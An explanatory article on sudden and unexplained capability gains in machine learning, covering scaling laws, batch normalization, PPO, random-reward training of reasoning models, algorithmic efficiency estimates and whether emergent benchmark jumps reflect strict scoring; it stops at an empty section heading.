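# Sudden, poorly understood capability gains in machine learning and the forecasting of discontinuous progress

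## What makes a gain sudden, surprising or unexplained

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs, called models, acquire abilities from examples instead of from hand-written rules. A capability gain is an increase in what a model can do, as seen in tests or everyday use. Some gains arrived faster than practitioners expected, and some came from methods whose inventors could not explain why they worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably" and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. It lists both problems among the obstacles to managing the technology.

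People often describe a gain as surprising, unexplained and sudden all at once, and the field's vocabulary makes these properties easy to confuse. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that writers on language models use "emergence" both for sudden or surprising jumps in accuracy and for abilities that nobody trained the model to have. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a similar set of rival definitions, one of which includes both sharpness and unpredictability. Separating these properties requires a little background on how developers build language models and measure their performance.

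### Building and scoring a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable connections. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training begins with random connection strengths. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run up to trillions of tokens through the network, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the connections to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers don't program in grammar or arithmetic, and the model learns whatever it learns of them because they help it predict the next token.

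A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They first show it examples of instructions carried out well, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones. Where a correct answer exists, as in mathematics or programming, a checking program can assign the rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes one common recipe, in which the model writes several answers to one problem, the checker marks each of them, and the algorithm sets the rewards according to their relative quality. Such training helps to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The safety report's experts judge that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from these later stages of training, and from extra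 computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone.

During pretraining, developers track the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the model's average surprise per token when it predicts text it has not seen. The surprise at each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprise of 0.69, 1/100 gives 4.6, and 1 gives zero, so lower is better. The average can never reach zero, because human text is not fully predictable. It also combines every kind of token, including commas, French verbs and sums, so a model could learn to add while its loss barely changed.

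A benchmark tests abilities more directly. It is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. On MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, guessing scores 25%. Benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data, however, and a test that leading models get almost entirely right leaves little room to measure further gains, sudden or slow.

### What a scaling law extrapolates

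A scaling law is a fitted formula that links loss or scores to model size, data or training compute. Researchers train a range of affordable models, fit a curve through the results and read off what a much more expensive model should achieve. The best-known example comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it in 2022 to more than 400 models. With the values that van Duijn and colleagues give, it reads:

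*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable connections) and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the unpredictability of text itself, the next term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited data. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these two terms are 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss is 1.94. Doubling the parameters cuts the model-size term by about a fifth, whatever the starting size. Because the relationship is this regular, a company can estimate the result of a very expensive training run before paying for it.

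The formula predicts loss, but predicting a particular ability from loss is much less reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss have a similar spread of abilities, even across different architectures, as long as the mix of pretraining data stays the same. It also reports that the relation between loss and a given ability is not always predictable, or even one-directional. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a given day. A smooth total may even consist of many small jumps, a view that *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports. The formula also has no term for reinforcement learning after pretraining, the source of many recent gains.

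### Three properties that come apart

A gain is sudden if the curve is steep over a short stretch of its horizontal axis. It is surprising if it departs from a forecast, so whether it is surprising depends on whose forecast is used. It is unexplained if nobody knows the cause, and someone may find the cause years later even though the graph stays the same.

A change can be abrupt without being surprising or unexplained, as happened with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team was building in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction dies away if each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, but sustains itself once the pile passes a threshold above which each generation is larger. The team understood this and knew roughly when the pile would reach the threshold. Herbert Anderson, who ran the night shift, recalled in an account on the Nuclear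 Museum site that they had used data from earlier nights to estimate that it would become critical at the 51st layer. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, Fermi told his colleague Compton on the day that the next withdrawal of the control rod would make the reaction self-sustaining, and it did.

Whether a gain is surprising depends on the observer and on what is measured. When OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, the model's loss matched the company's forecast. But Gwern Branwen wrote in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most people, himself included, were surprised that such a large model did not run into diminishing returns. He had thought the curves were already starting to bend. The model could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability Branwen calls unpredicted.

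A gain can also surprise people even when it comes with an explanation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on making models bigger. DeepMind's Gopher fits that advice, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann's team found instead that size and data should grow about equally, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and that most large models of the day had been trained on far too little text. Their own model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and took a similar amount of compute. The formula above gives Chinchilla a lower loss than Gopher, 1.94 against 1.99. Loss changes smoothly with size and data in that formula, so the improvement came from balancing the two better and involved no jump. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the earlier error to Kaplan's team extrapolating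 from the early part of training runs, before the models had converged, which biased the advice towards size.

A gain can be explained at one level but not at another. The formula accounts for Chinchilla's advantage, but the formula itself also needs explaining. As Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a scaling law may summarise behaviour without supplying a complete causal mechanism. Here progress was smooth and well predicted, but the reason for it remained unknown. After the industry had relied on these curves for years, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) could still write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no theory predicted the curves' exponents for any modern language model trained on natural text.

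They then offered one for the case where data is the bottleneck. The correlation between two tokens fades with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*^−β. Correlations estimated from a corpus of *P* tokens have sampling noise of about *P*^−1/2, and a model can use only those that exceed the noise, which limits it to about *P*^(1/2β) tokens of context. As the usable context *n* grows, uncertainty about the next token falls toward a floor, and the excess above that floor shrinks as *n*^−γ. Together, these relations imply that the loss above its floor should fall as *P*^(−γ/2β). Both exponents are properties of the text, and the predicted slope matched experiments on two modest collections, one of children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles. The result is impressive, but the setting is restricted, and the origin of the scaling laws is still unsettled. *Neural Scaling Universality*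 (2026) contrasts the mainstream view, that the laws come from power-law structure in the data, with a newer view that they come from generic mechanisms that need no such structure.

A single method can be just as poorly understood even when its gain is small. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changed one type of layer in the standard language-model design so that it multiplies two transformed copies of its input, with one acting as a gate on the other. With parameters and computation held equal, one variant, SwiGLU, lowered the loss from 1.677 to 1.636. In shorter runs the gain was several times larger than the variation between repeats, so it was real. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, when these layers were widespread in open models, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, still called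 the reasons unclear. Their analysis of simplified two-layer networks suggests that gating speeds up training but does little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data.

Sometimes a gain is sudden, surprising and unexplained all at once. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* describes how two OpenAI researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, tried to teach a model to add, but it only memorised sums. They accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and found that a model could now add numbers it had never seen. Cases like this are memorable, which is probably why people treat the three properties as one.

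### Jumps, trend breaks and the choice of axis

An abrupt gain can be a one-off jump, which raises the curve without changing its slope, or a trend break, which changes the slope permanently. In the invented scores below, all three columns start out gaining 4 points a year.

| Year | Steady trend | One-off jump | Trend break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
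| 4 | 22 | 34 | 26 |
| 5 | 26 | 38 | 34 |
| 6 | 30 | 42 | 42 |
| 7 | 34 | 46 | 50 |
| 8 | 38 | 50 | 58 |

In year 4 the jump attracts more attention. It puts the score 12 points above the old trend, or three years ahead of schedule, and the score stays three years ahead. The trend break is only one year ahead in year 4, but it gains another year every year. By year 6 the two columns show the same score, and someone who saw only that score could not tell which process had produced it. If both continued to year 12, the score would be 66 after the jump and 90 after the trend break. The trend break matters more to a forecaster, but it takes several more data points to recognise.

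How sudden a gain looks also depends on the axes. A logarithmic vertical axis shows equal percentage growth as equal distance. The trend-break column grows by 44% in year 4 and then by 31%, 24%, 19% and 16%, so on a logarithmic axis a lasting doubling of the pace looks like one good year followed by a slowdown. Conversely, a quantity that doubles every year looks explosive on an ordinary axis but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one. Both plots are accurate, but an analyst who picks the axis after seeing the surprising point can make nearly any gain look sudden or routine, so it is better to use the axis on which the earlier record was regular.

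The scale of the horizontal axis matters just as much. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. They describe the graph as a hockey stick. Accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling of size between 6 and 13 billion parameters and by about 19 points per doubling after that, so the curve does bend sharply upwards on a logarithmic size axis. Per billion parameters, however, accuracy rose faster at first, by about 1 point, and then by less than half a point. With so few models in the comparison, which part of the curve looks sudden depends on the choice of axis.

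Any gain that is smooth in compute can be sudden in calendar time if a developer has a large enough budget to scale up quickly. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and came out about a year later. Its loss was in line with the trend for model size, but the improvement was sudden in time because OpenAI had increased model size by two orders of magnitude in one step. Calendar time still matters to governments and businesses, and people who study the history of technology often measure a discontinuity by how many years early it arrived.

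This leaves three separate questions. The first is how researchers find the cause of a success after the fact, and how often they get it wrong. The second is how a run of surprises should change the next forecast, since a surprise may be due as much to the forecaster as to the technology. The third and most speculative is whether, if capability gains can come before explanations, AI systems might speed up AI research until past trends no longer help predict progress. Such a singularity-like transition could happen without anyone being able to explain why.

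## How methods come to work before anyone knows why

A new method in machine learning typically begins when someone changes part of a network or its training and the score rises. The paper reporting the gain includes an explanation, usually the hunch that prompted the change, so the explanation predates any test of it. Other researchers adopt the method because it works, and they repeat the explanation because it sounds plausible. Years later, someone may run an experiment that could disprove it. The explanation then survives, is replaced or remains in dispute.

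The main tool for such experiments is ablation, which means removing or swapping one part of a method to see whether the gain depends on it. An ablation can show that a part matters in a given setup, but not why. It can also mislead when two parts do the same job, because removing either one alone changes little. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that many papers skip this step. They wrote that researchers often make several changes at once and credit the most novel one, when the gain came from a minor tweak or better tuning of the settings. They also criticised papers that present speculation as explanation.

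### Layer-by-layer pretraining

Before 2006 most researchers found networks with many layers very hard to train. Training works backwards from the last layer to calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change to each connection would alter the error at the output. In deep networks of the time, the gradient shrank along the way, so the early layers learned little. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got around this by training one layer at a time on unlabelled data, so that each layer learned to model the output of the layer below, and then adjusting the whole network using labels. (Language-model pretraining is different, since it trains all the layers together.) Their network achieved an excellent result on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, misreading 1.25% of the test images.

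The accepted explanation was that the layer-by-layer stage gave ordinary training a good starting point. In 2010 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues compared competing explanations and concluded that the stage worked mainly by steering the network towards solutions that carry over to new data. Neither explanation addressed whether deep networks needed the stage.

The same year, Dan Cireşan and colleagues left out layer-by-layer pretraining. They trained large, plain networks on a graphics processor, using a constant supply of newly distorted MNIST digits, and got the error down to 0.35%. This showed that pretraining was unnecessary, but because they had changed both compute and data, it did not show which change had made it so. In 2011, Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio ran a cleaner comparison, varying the pretraining and the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input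 into its output) separately. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, pretraining cut the error of networks with the older tanh function from 19.3% to 17.7%. With rectifiers, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, the error was 16.4% without pretraining and 16.5% with it. Pretraining had been compensating for a poor activation function. Glorot and Bengio had also shown that better scaling of the initial random connection weights keeps the signal from fading.

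Pretraining still helped rectifier networks slightly on MNIST, so the conclusion holds best where labelled data is plentiful. Some researchers also still expected pretraining to help after this evidence appeared. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton left it out of AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep learning famous in 2012, to keep their experiments simple, but wrote that they expected it would have helped.

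### Batch normalization

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalization in 2015. It takes the values that a unit produces over a batch of training examples, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. With it, an image classifier reached its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. They attributed the speedup to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". Whenever training updates one layer, the inputs to all later layers change, and those layers have to adapt. They argued that normalization kept those inputs steadier.

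By 2018 batch normalization was a default in most deep learning models, but Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, found little concrete evidence that it worked by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. They trained three versions of an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs: one plain, one with batch normalization, and one with batch normalization followed by random noise. The noise shifted the mean and variance of every unit's output by amounts that changed at each step, making the inputs to the noisy network's layers less stable than those in the plain network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized one and far better than the plain one, which should not have happened if stability were the cause of the benefit. The noise was strong enough to matter, since the same amount stopped the plain network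 from training at all.

Mean and variance might not capture the kind of shift the original explanation had in mind, so the team also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when training updates the layers before it. This is closer to the idea of a moving target. By this measure, batch normalization often made the shift worse. A 25-layer linear network had almost no shift without batch normalization. With it, the gradients before and after an update were nearly uncorrelated, yet the network performed much better.

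Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different cause, that batch normalization smooths the loss as a function of the network's parameters. When the loss is smooth, a gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, so training can safely take bigger steps. They proved a bound for a single layer:

‖∇*L*ₙ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (‖∇*L*‖² − ⟨1, ∇*L*⟩²/*m* − ⟨∇*L*, *ŷ*⟩²/*m*)

∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's outputs without normalization, and ∇*L*ₙ is the gradient with it. The batch has *m* examples, σ is the standard deviation of the outputs over the batch, *ŷ* is the normalized outputs and γ is the learned scale. The two subtracted terms are squares and cannot be negative, so normalization cannot make the gradient larger when γ is no larger than σ. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) also describes the smoothing as considerable only in certain situations, such as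 when γ is smaller than σ.

The best evidence that batch normalization works by smoothing the loss came from variants that divided by other measures of size instead of the standard deviation. They made the layers' inputs shift more than in a plain network, yet they smoothed the loss and sped up training about as well as batch normalization did. This is strong evidence against the original explanation, that batch normalization works by reducing those shifts. It is weaker evidence for smoothness, since no experiment varied smoothness while holding everything else fixed. The thesis *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes another explanation, in which normalization biases residual networks (whose signals can bypass layers) toward shallow paths early in training, which in turn smooths the loss. The original explanation is wrong in its usual form, and smoothness is probably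 part of the answer.

### PPO and its unlisted extras

It is even harder to tell why a method works in reinforcement learning, where results vary between runs and the code contains many small choices. John Schulman and colleagues designed two well-known algorithms to stop any one update from changing a model's behaviour too much. TRPO (2015) enforces a limit through a compute-intensive calculation at each step. PPO (2017) uses a simpler rule called clipping. Clipping takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio further once it leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. PPO was easier to use and scored higher, and people attributed the improvement to clipping.

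In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues found nine additional techniques in the standard PPO program, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. They tested each algorithm they studied with and without these techniques on simulated robots that learn to move.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
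| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Walker2d, standard PPO scores 501 points higher than plain TRPO, but PPO without its extras scores 56 points lower. When both have the extras, PPO leads by 242 points on Walker2d, while TRPO wins by a wide margin on Humanoid. The core algorithm has some effect, but most of PPO's reputed advantage came from the extras, which nobody had advertised.

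### Random rewards that raise maths scores

GRPO, a descendant of PPO that keeps PPO's clipping, is widely used to train reasoning models. It reinforces the answers to a problem that score above the average of their group. The natural explanation for the gains is that the model learns from feedback on which answers are right.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with useless rewards in place of correct ones. Alibaba's maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards added 29.1 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label added 24.1, and rewarding answers by coin toss added 21.4. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the useless rewards or got worse.

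The coin toss works like a placebo in a drug trial. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that any explanation of a change in a model's behaviour should pass such a test, to separate the effect of the intervention from general drift during training. In this case, the coin toss reproduced nearly three-quarters of the effect, which cast doubt on the results of the many papers that had tested new training signals only on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues reran two of those methods on other model families and found that most of the gains did not carry over.

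The team's explanation was that training brought out a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 61% of those answers right, against 28% of the rest. Training with the useless rewards raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. Making the model open each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score to 64.4% without any training, while the same sentence cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the team withheld rewards from answers containing Python, a reward for correct formatting stopped helping, but the wrong-label reward still worked on MATH-500, so the code habit can explain only part of the gain.

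In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test questions. When given the first 60% of each question, Qwen completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated questions correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero. The team then repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards did not reliably help, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

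Besides the risk of leakage, that experiment changed the kind of problem and made the correct reward graded instead of all-or-nothing. Wu and colleagues found another problem with the original result. The untrained model scored much better without its official chat template, and much of the apparent gain only brought it back up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a method credited with better reasoning should at least beat what a good prompt alone achieves.

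In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorised answers inside the network. They copied activity from a Qwen model trained on useless rewards into the same model before that training, one layer at a time, and traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20. Turning certain units in those layers up or down strengthened or suppressed the gain on leaked benchmarks. Llama showed no such pattern. Qwen also improved slightly on a clean benchmark, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The team suggests that formatting and existing ability explain this improvement.

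A model's memory and habits don't explain how random rewards can push it in any direction. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards cancel out on average. Clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability, might introduce a bias. If a token already has a probability of 0.85, a 20% band sets its upper limit at 1.02. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never limits the increase. A token at 0.5, however, reaches its limit at 0.6. This difference favours whatever the model was already likely to write. Shao and colleagues raised this as a hypothesis in the first version of their paper, from June 2025, and left the exact mechanism to future work. Their revised abstract, from February 2026, presents clipping as the explanation.

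By then, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had reported almost the opposite in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less than the rest of the training signal. Random rewards also improved a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's answers, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

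Their alternative explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If *c* of the *G* answers in a group are correct, random rewards destroy on average *c*(*G* − *c*)/*G* units of the signal that should favour correct answers. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 units when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are. In every case, the loss equals the entire correct signal. The formula may help to explain why strong models train more smoothly under noise, but the average push towards correct answers is still zero.

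In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative control so far. They took two snapshots of one OLMo model, from just before and just after it began training on curated, task-focused data. They then trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. On answers written by the earlier snapshot, the earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. On the later snapshot's answers, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Since both snapshots received the same answers and rewards, the difference must lie in the model that was learning. The problems were synthetic, so leaked answers are an unlikely cause. In another experiment, the team replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but without the instruction no run exceeded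 23%.

The best runs were unusual. One took the later snapshot from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain in that group was only 4.5 points. Random rewards seem to send a model on a random walk that occasionally reaches a useful habit, and some models start closer to such habits than others. Wrong labels can also do harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training entirely on incorrect, model-generated labels severely degraded performance, because the model was easily rewarded for errors it already tended to make.

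The cause is still unsettled, but developers have already relied on one proposed explanation, memorisation. *Olmo 3* (2025) trained its model with random rewards, found no gain, and took this as a sign that no test questions had leaked into the model's data. That inference holds only if memorisation explains the effect. If Mao and colleagues are right, a model that has never seen the test questions can still gain from random rewards, and a model can fail to gain because it is at the wrong stage of training.

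### Where a decade of efficiency gains came from

Progress across the whole field is also hard to attribute to particular innovations. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language-model training about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Such estimates measure the improvement left over after accounting for extra compute, so they don't identify which innovations were responsible.

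Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find them by removing well-known innovations from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and newer activation functions, a family that includes Shazeer's "divine benevolence" layers, made only a small difference. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9 because their benefits overlap. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested raised the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

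Their proposed explanation is that a few innovations become more valuable with scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The multiplier grows like this when two scaling laws have different exponents. If the loss above its floor falls as *C*^−*a* for the old design and *C*^−*b* for the new one, where *C* is compute and *b* is larger than *a*, the multiplier grows as *C*^(1−*a*/*b*). With *b* a quarter larger than *a*, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the new design's advantage by about 1.6.

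Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, the training compute typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer, 3.7 to Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data, and 2.6 to everything else they included. The product is about 3,360, and the first two innovations, whose effects depend on scale, account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. Their analysis leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

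These figures are less secure than the ablations. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers an enormous range, over which the effect of a small error in an exponent grows. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gains when the team varied the gap between exponents by 25%. The LSTM may also have been poorly tuned. For comparison, researchers long believed that SGD, an older optimization method, was inherently worse than its successor Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with better settings. Even if the figures are right, they show where the gains came from but don't explain why transformers scale better.

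### Alchemy or engineering

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, used an award speech at the field's leading conference to say that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had produced metallurgy and dyes, but said it was a poor basis for systems that influence health care and public debate. One of his examples was batch normalization, which everyone said reduced internal covariate shift, though nobody had shown why reducing it would speed up training. Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, replied that engineering had almost always come before theory, as the telescope had come before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also warned that the same demand for theory had led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than a decade, despite good evidence that they worked.

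The five cases support LeCun's point that working methods come before their explanations. Batch normalization trained networks faster while its explanation was wrong, and waiting for the right one would have set the field back years. But his analogy suggests that explanations come late because they need a science that doesn't exist yet, and this fits few of the cases. The noise test required no new theory, and Ioffe and Szegedy could have run it in 2015 on a modest network. Anyone could have added PPO's extras to TRPO in 2017. The field lacked control experiments, which are the kind of simple experiment Rahimi had asked for. The comparison to thermodynamics better fits the open questions, such as why the transformer's exponent is steeper. Rahimi's criticism applies more to the explanations than to the methods. Shazeer offered an honest alternative when he reported a controlled measurement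 of the gain and joked about its cause instead of inventing an explanation.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes much further than LeCun and argues that theory may never catch up with practice. Cheng reasons that if readable rules could fully describe a language model, they would amount to an expert system, the hand-written software of the 1980s, and expert systems are weaker than language models. But the failure of the rule sets people wrote in the 1980s is weak evidence about every possible rule set. An explanation also doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Hoffmann's team did not need a full account of a network to discover that most large models had too little training data.

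### Why explanations stay late

Machine learning researchers can work without explanations for a long time because benchmarks give them fast feedback. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the metrics used to judge systems are also the targets that developers optimise, whereas in medicine practical and ethical limits rule out such rapid trial and error. Developers keep a method that raises the score whether or not anyone can explain why it works, and experiments that test an explanation usually don't improve the score.

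Controls also take a lot of compute. Nine optional techniques can be combined in 512 ways, so Engstrom and colleagues tested every combination of only four, which still meant 16 configurations with several repeats and learning rates. Nobody repeats a months-long pretraining run to test one component. Researchers usually test on small models instead, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, these tests can badly understate the value of an innovation that helps more at larger scale, and might even make some innovations look harmful.

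New models usually differ from their predecessors in data, architecture and training at once, and outsiders often can't learn what changed. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI chose not to disclose the model's size, how much compute it used for training or how it built the dataset. Such secrecy is one reason people still dispute what caused the recent acceleration in AI progress.

A wrong explanation is more dangerous to a forecast than no explanation. A trend can continue whether or not anyone understands it, but a forecaster who relies on a wrong explanation may watch the wrong input. Someone who credited the revival of deep learning to layer-by-layer pretraining would have looked for the next advance in better pretraining, and missed the effect of rectifiers, labelled data and graphics processors. Someone who believed that correct rewards had improved Qwen's maths would have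 expected the same methods to work on Llama.

Even an accurate score can fail to reveal what determines later gains. Mao and colleagues found two snapshots of an OLMo model that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards, the best run from one snapshot reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Extrapolating from the shared starting score would not have predicted this difference.

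For the field as a whole, the danger is treating algorithmic progress as steady and independent of compute. Gundlach and colleagues show that its measured rate can depend heavily on the baseline. If a series of ever-larger transformers all use the same modern refinement, worth a constant factor of two, their algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. The 63% comes from applying larger compute budgets to an old invention, the transformer, and the growth would stop if those budgets stopped growing.

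Forecasts of automated AI research often make this assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the conventional model as *C* = *A* × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is algorithmic quality and *T* is training compute. In that model, a tenfold improvement in algorithms gives a tenfold increase in capability on existing hardware. If past improvements helped mainly at large scale, the same breakthrough could raise capability much less until developers had enough compute to use it.

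## How a test score can jump while a model improves steadily

Other tasks produced hockey-stick curves like the one for GPT-3's three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of them. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. According to *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), this definition of emergence is still the most used.

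GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition and subtraction rose clearly above zero at 13 billion parameters, a size that took about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest versions, with 70 to 280 billion, did much better. Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, required even greater scale. GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance at every size. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's design or training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

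These sizes come from certain models' results in 2022 and are a poor guide to how large a model must be to have an ability. The largest Gopher took over 40 times as much compute to train as the next largest in the comparison, so its MMLU score could have risen gradually anywhere in that gap. The sizes also differ between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion performed near chance, but a version of PaLM with only 62 billion did better. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

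### The effect of strict scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has *k* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*^*k*. For ten steps:

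| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of 10 | Chance of getting all 10 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose a model must get ten independent steps right to answer a question, and it gets each step right with probability *p*. Its expected score is *p*^10. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the score from 0.1% to only 3%, so the model seems stuck near zero. Nearly the same improvement, from 0.8 to 0.99, lifts the score from 11% to 90%. The slope of *p*^10 is 10*p*^9, so one extra percentage point of step accuracy adds about ten points to the score when *p* is near 1, but only 0.02 points when *p* is 0.5. Early progress is even harder to see on a small test, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score zero on 100 questions about nine times in ten.

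Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*, so that −ln *p* = (*c*/*N*)^*a* for some constants *c* and *a*. The chance of getting all *k* tokens right is then exp(−*k*(*c*/*N*)^*a*). If *a* were 0.5, a model would have to be 100 times larger to do as well on ten-token answers as on one-token answers. In this formula, longer answers move the curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without changing its shape, which leaves the smaller models on its flat part.

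### Removing jumps and creating them

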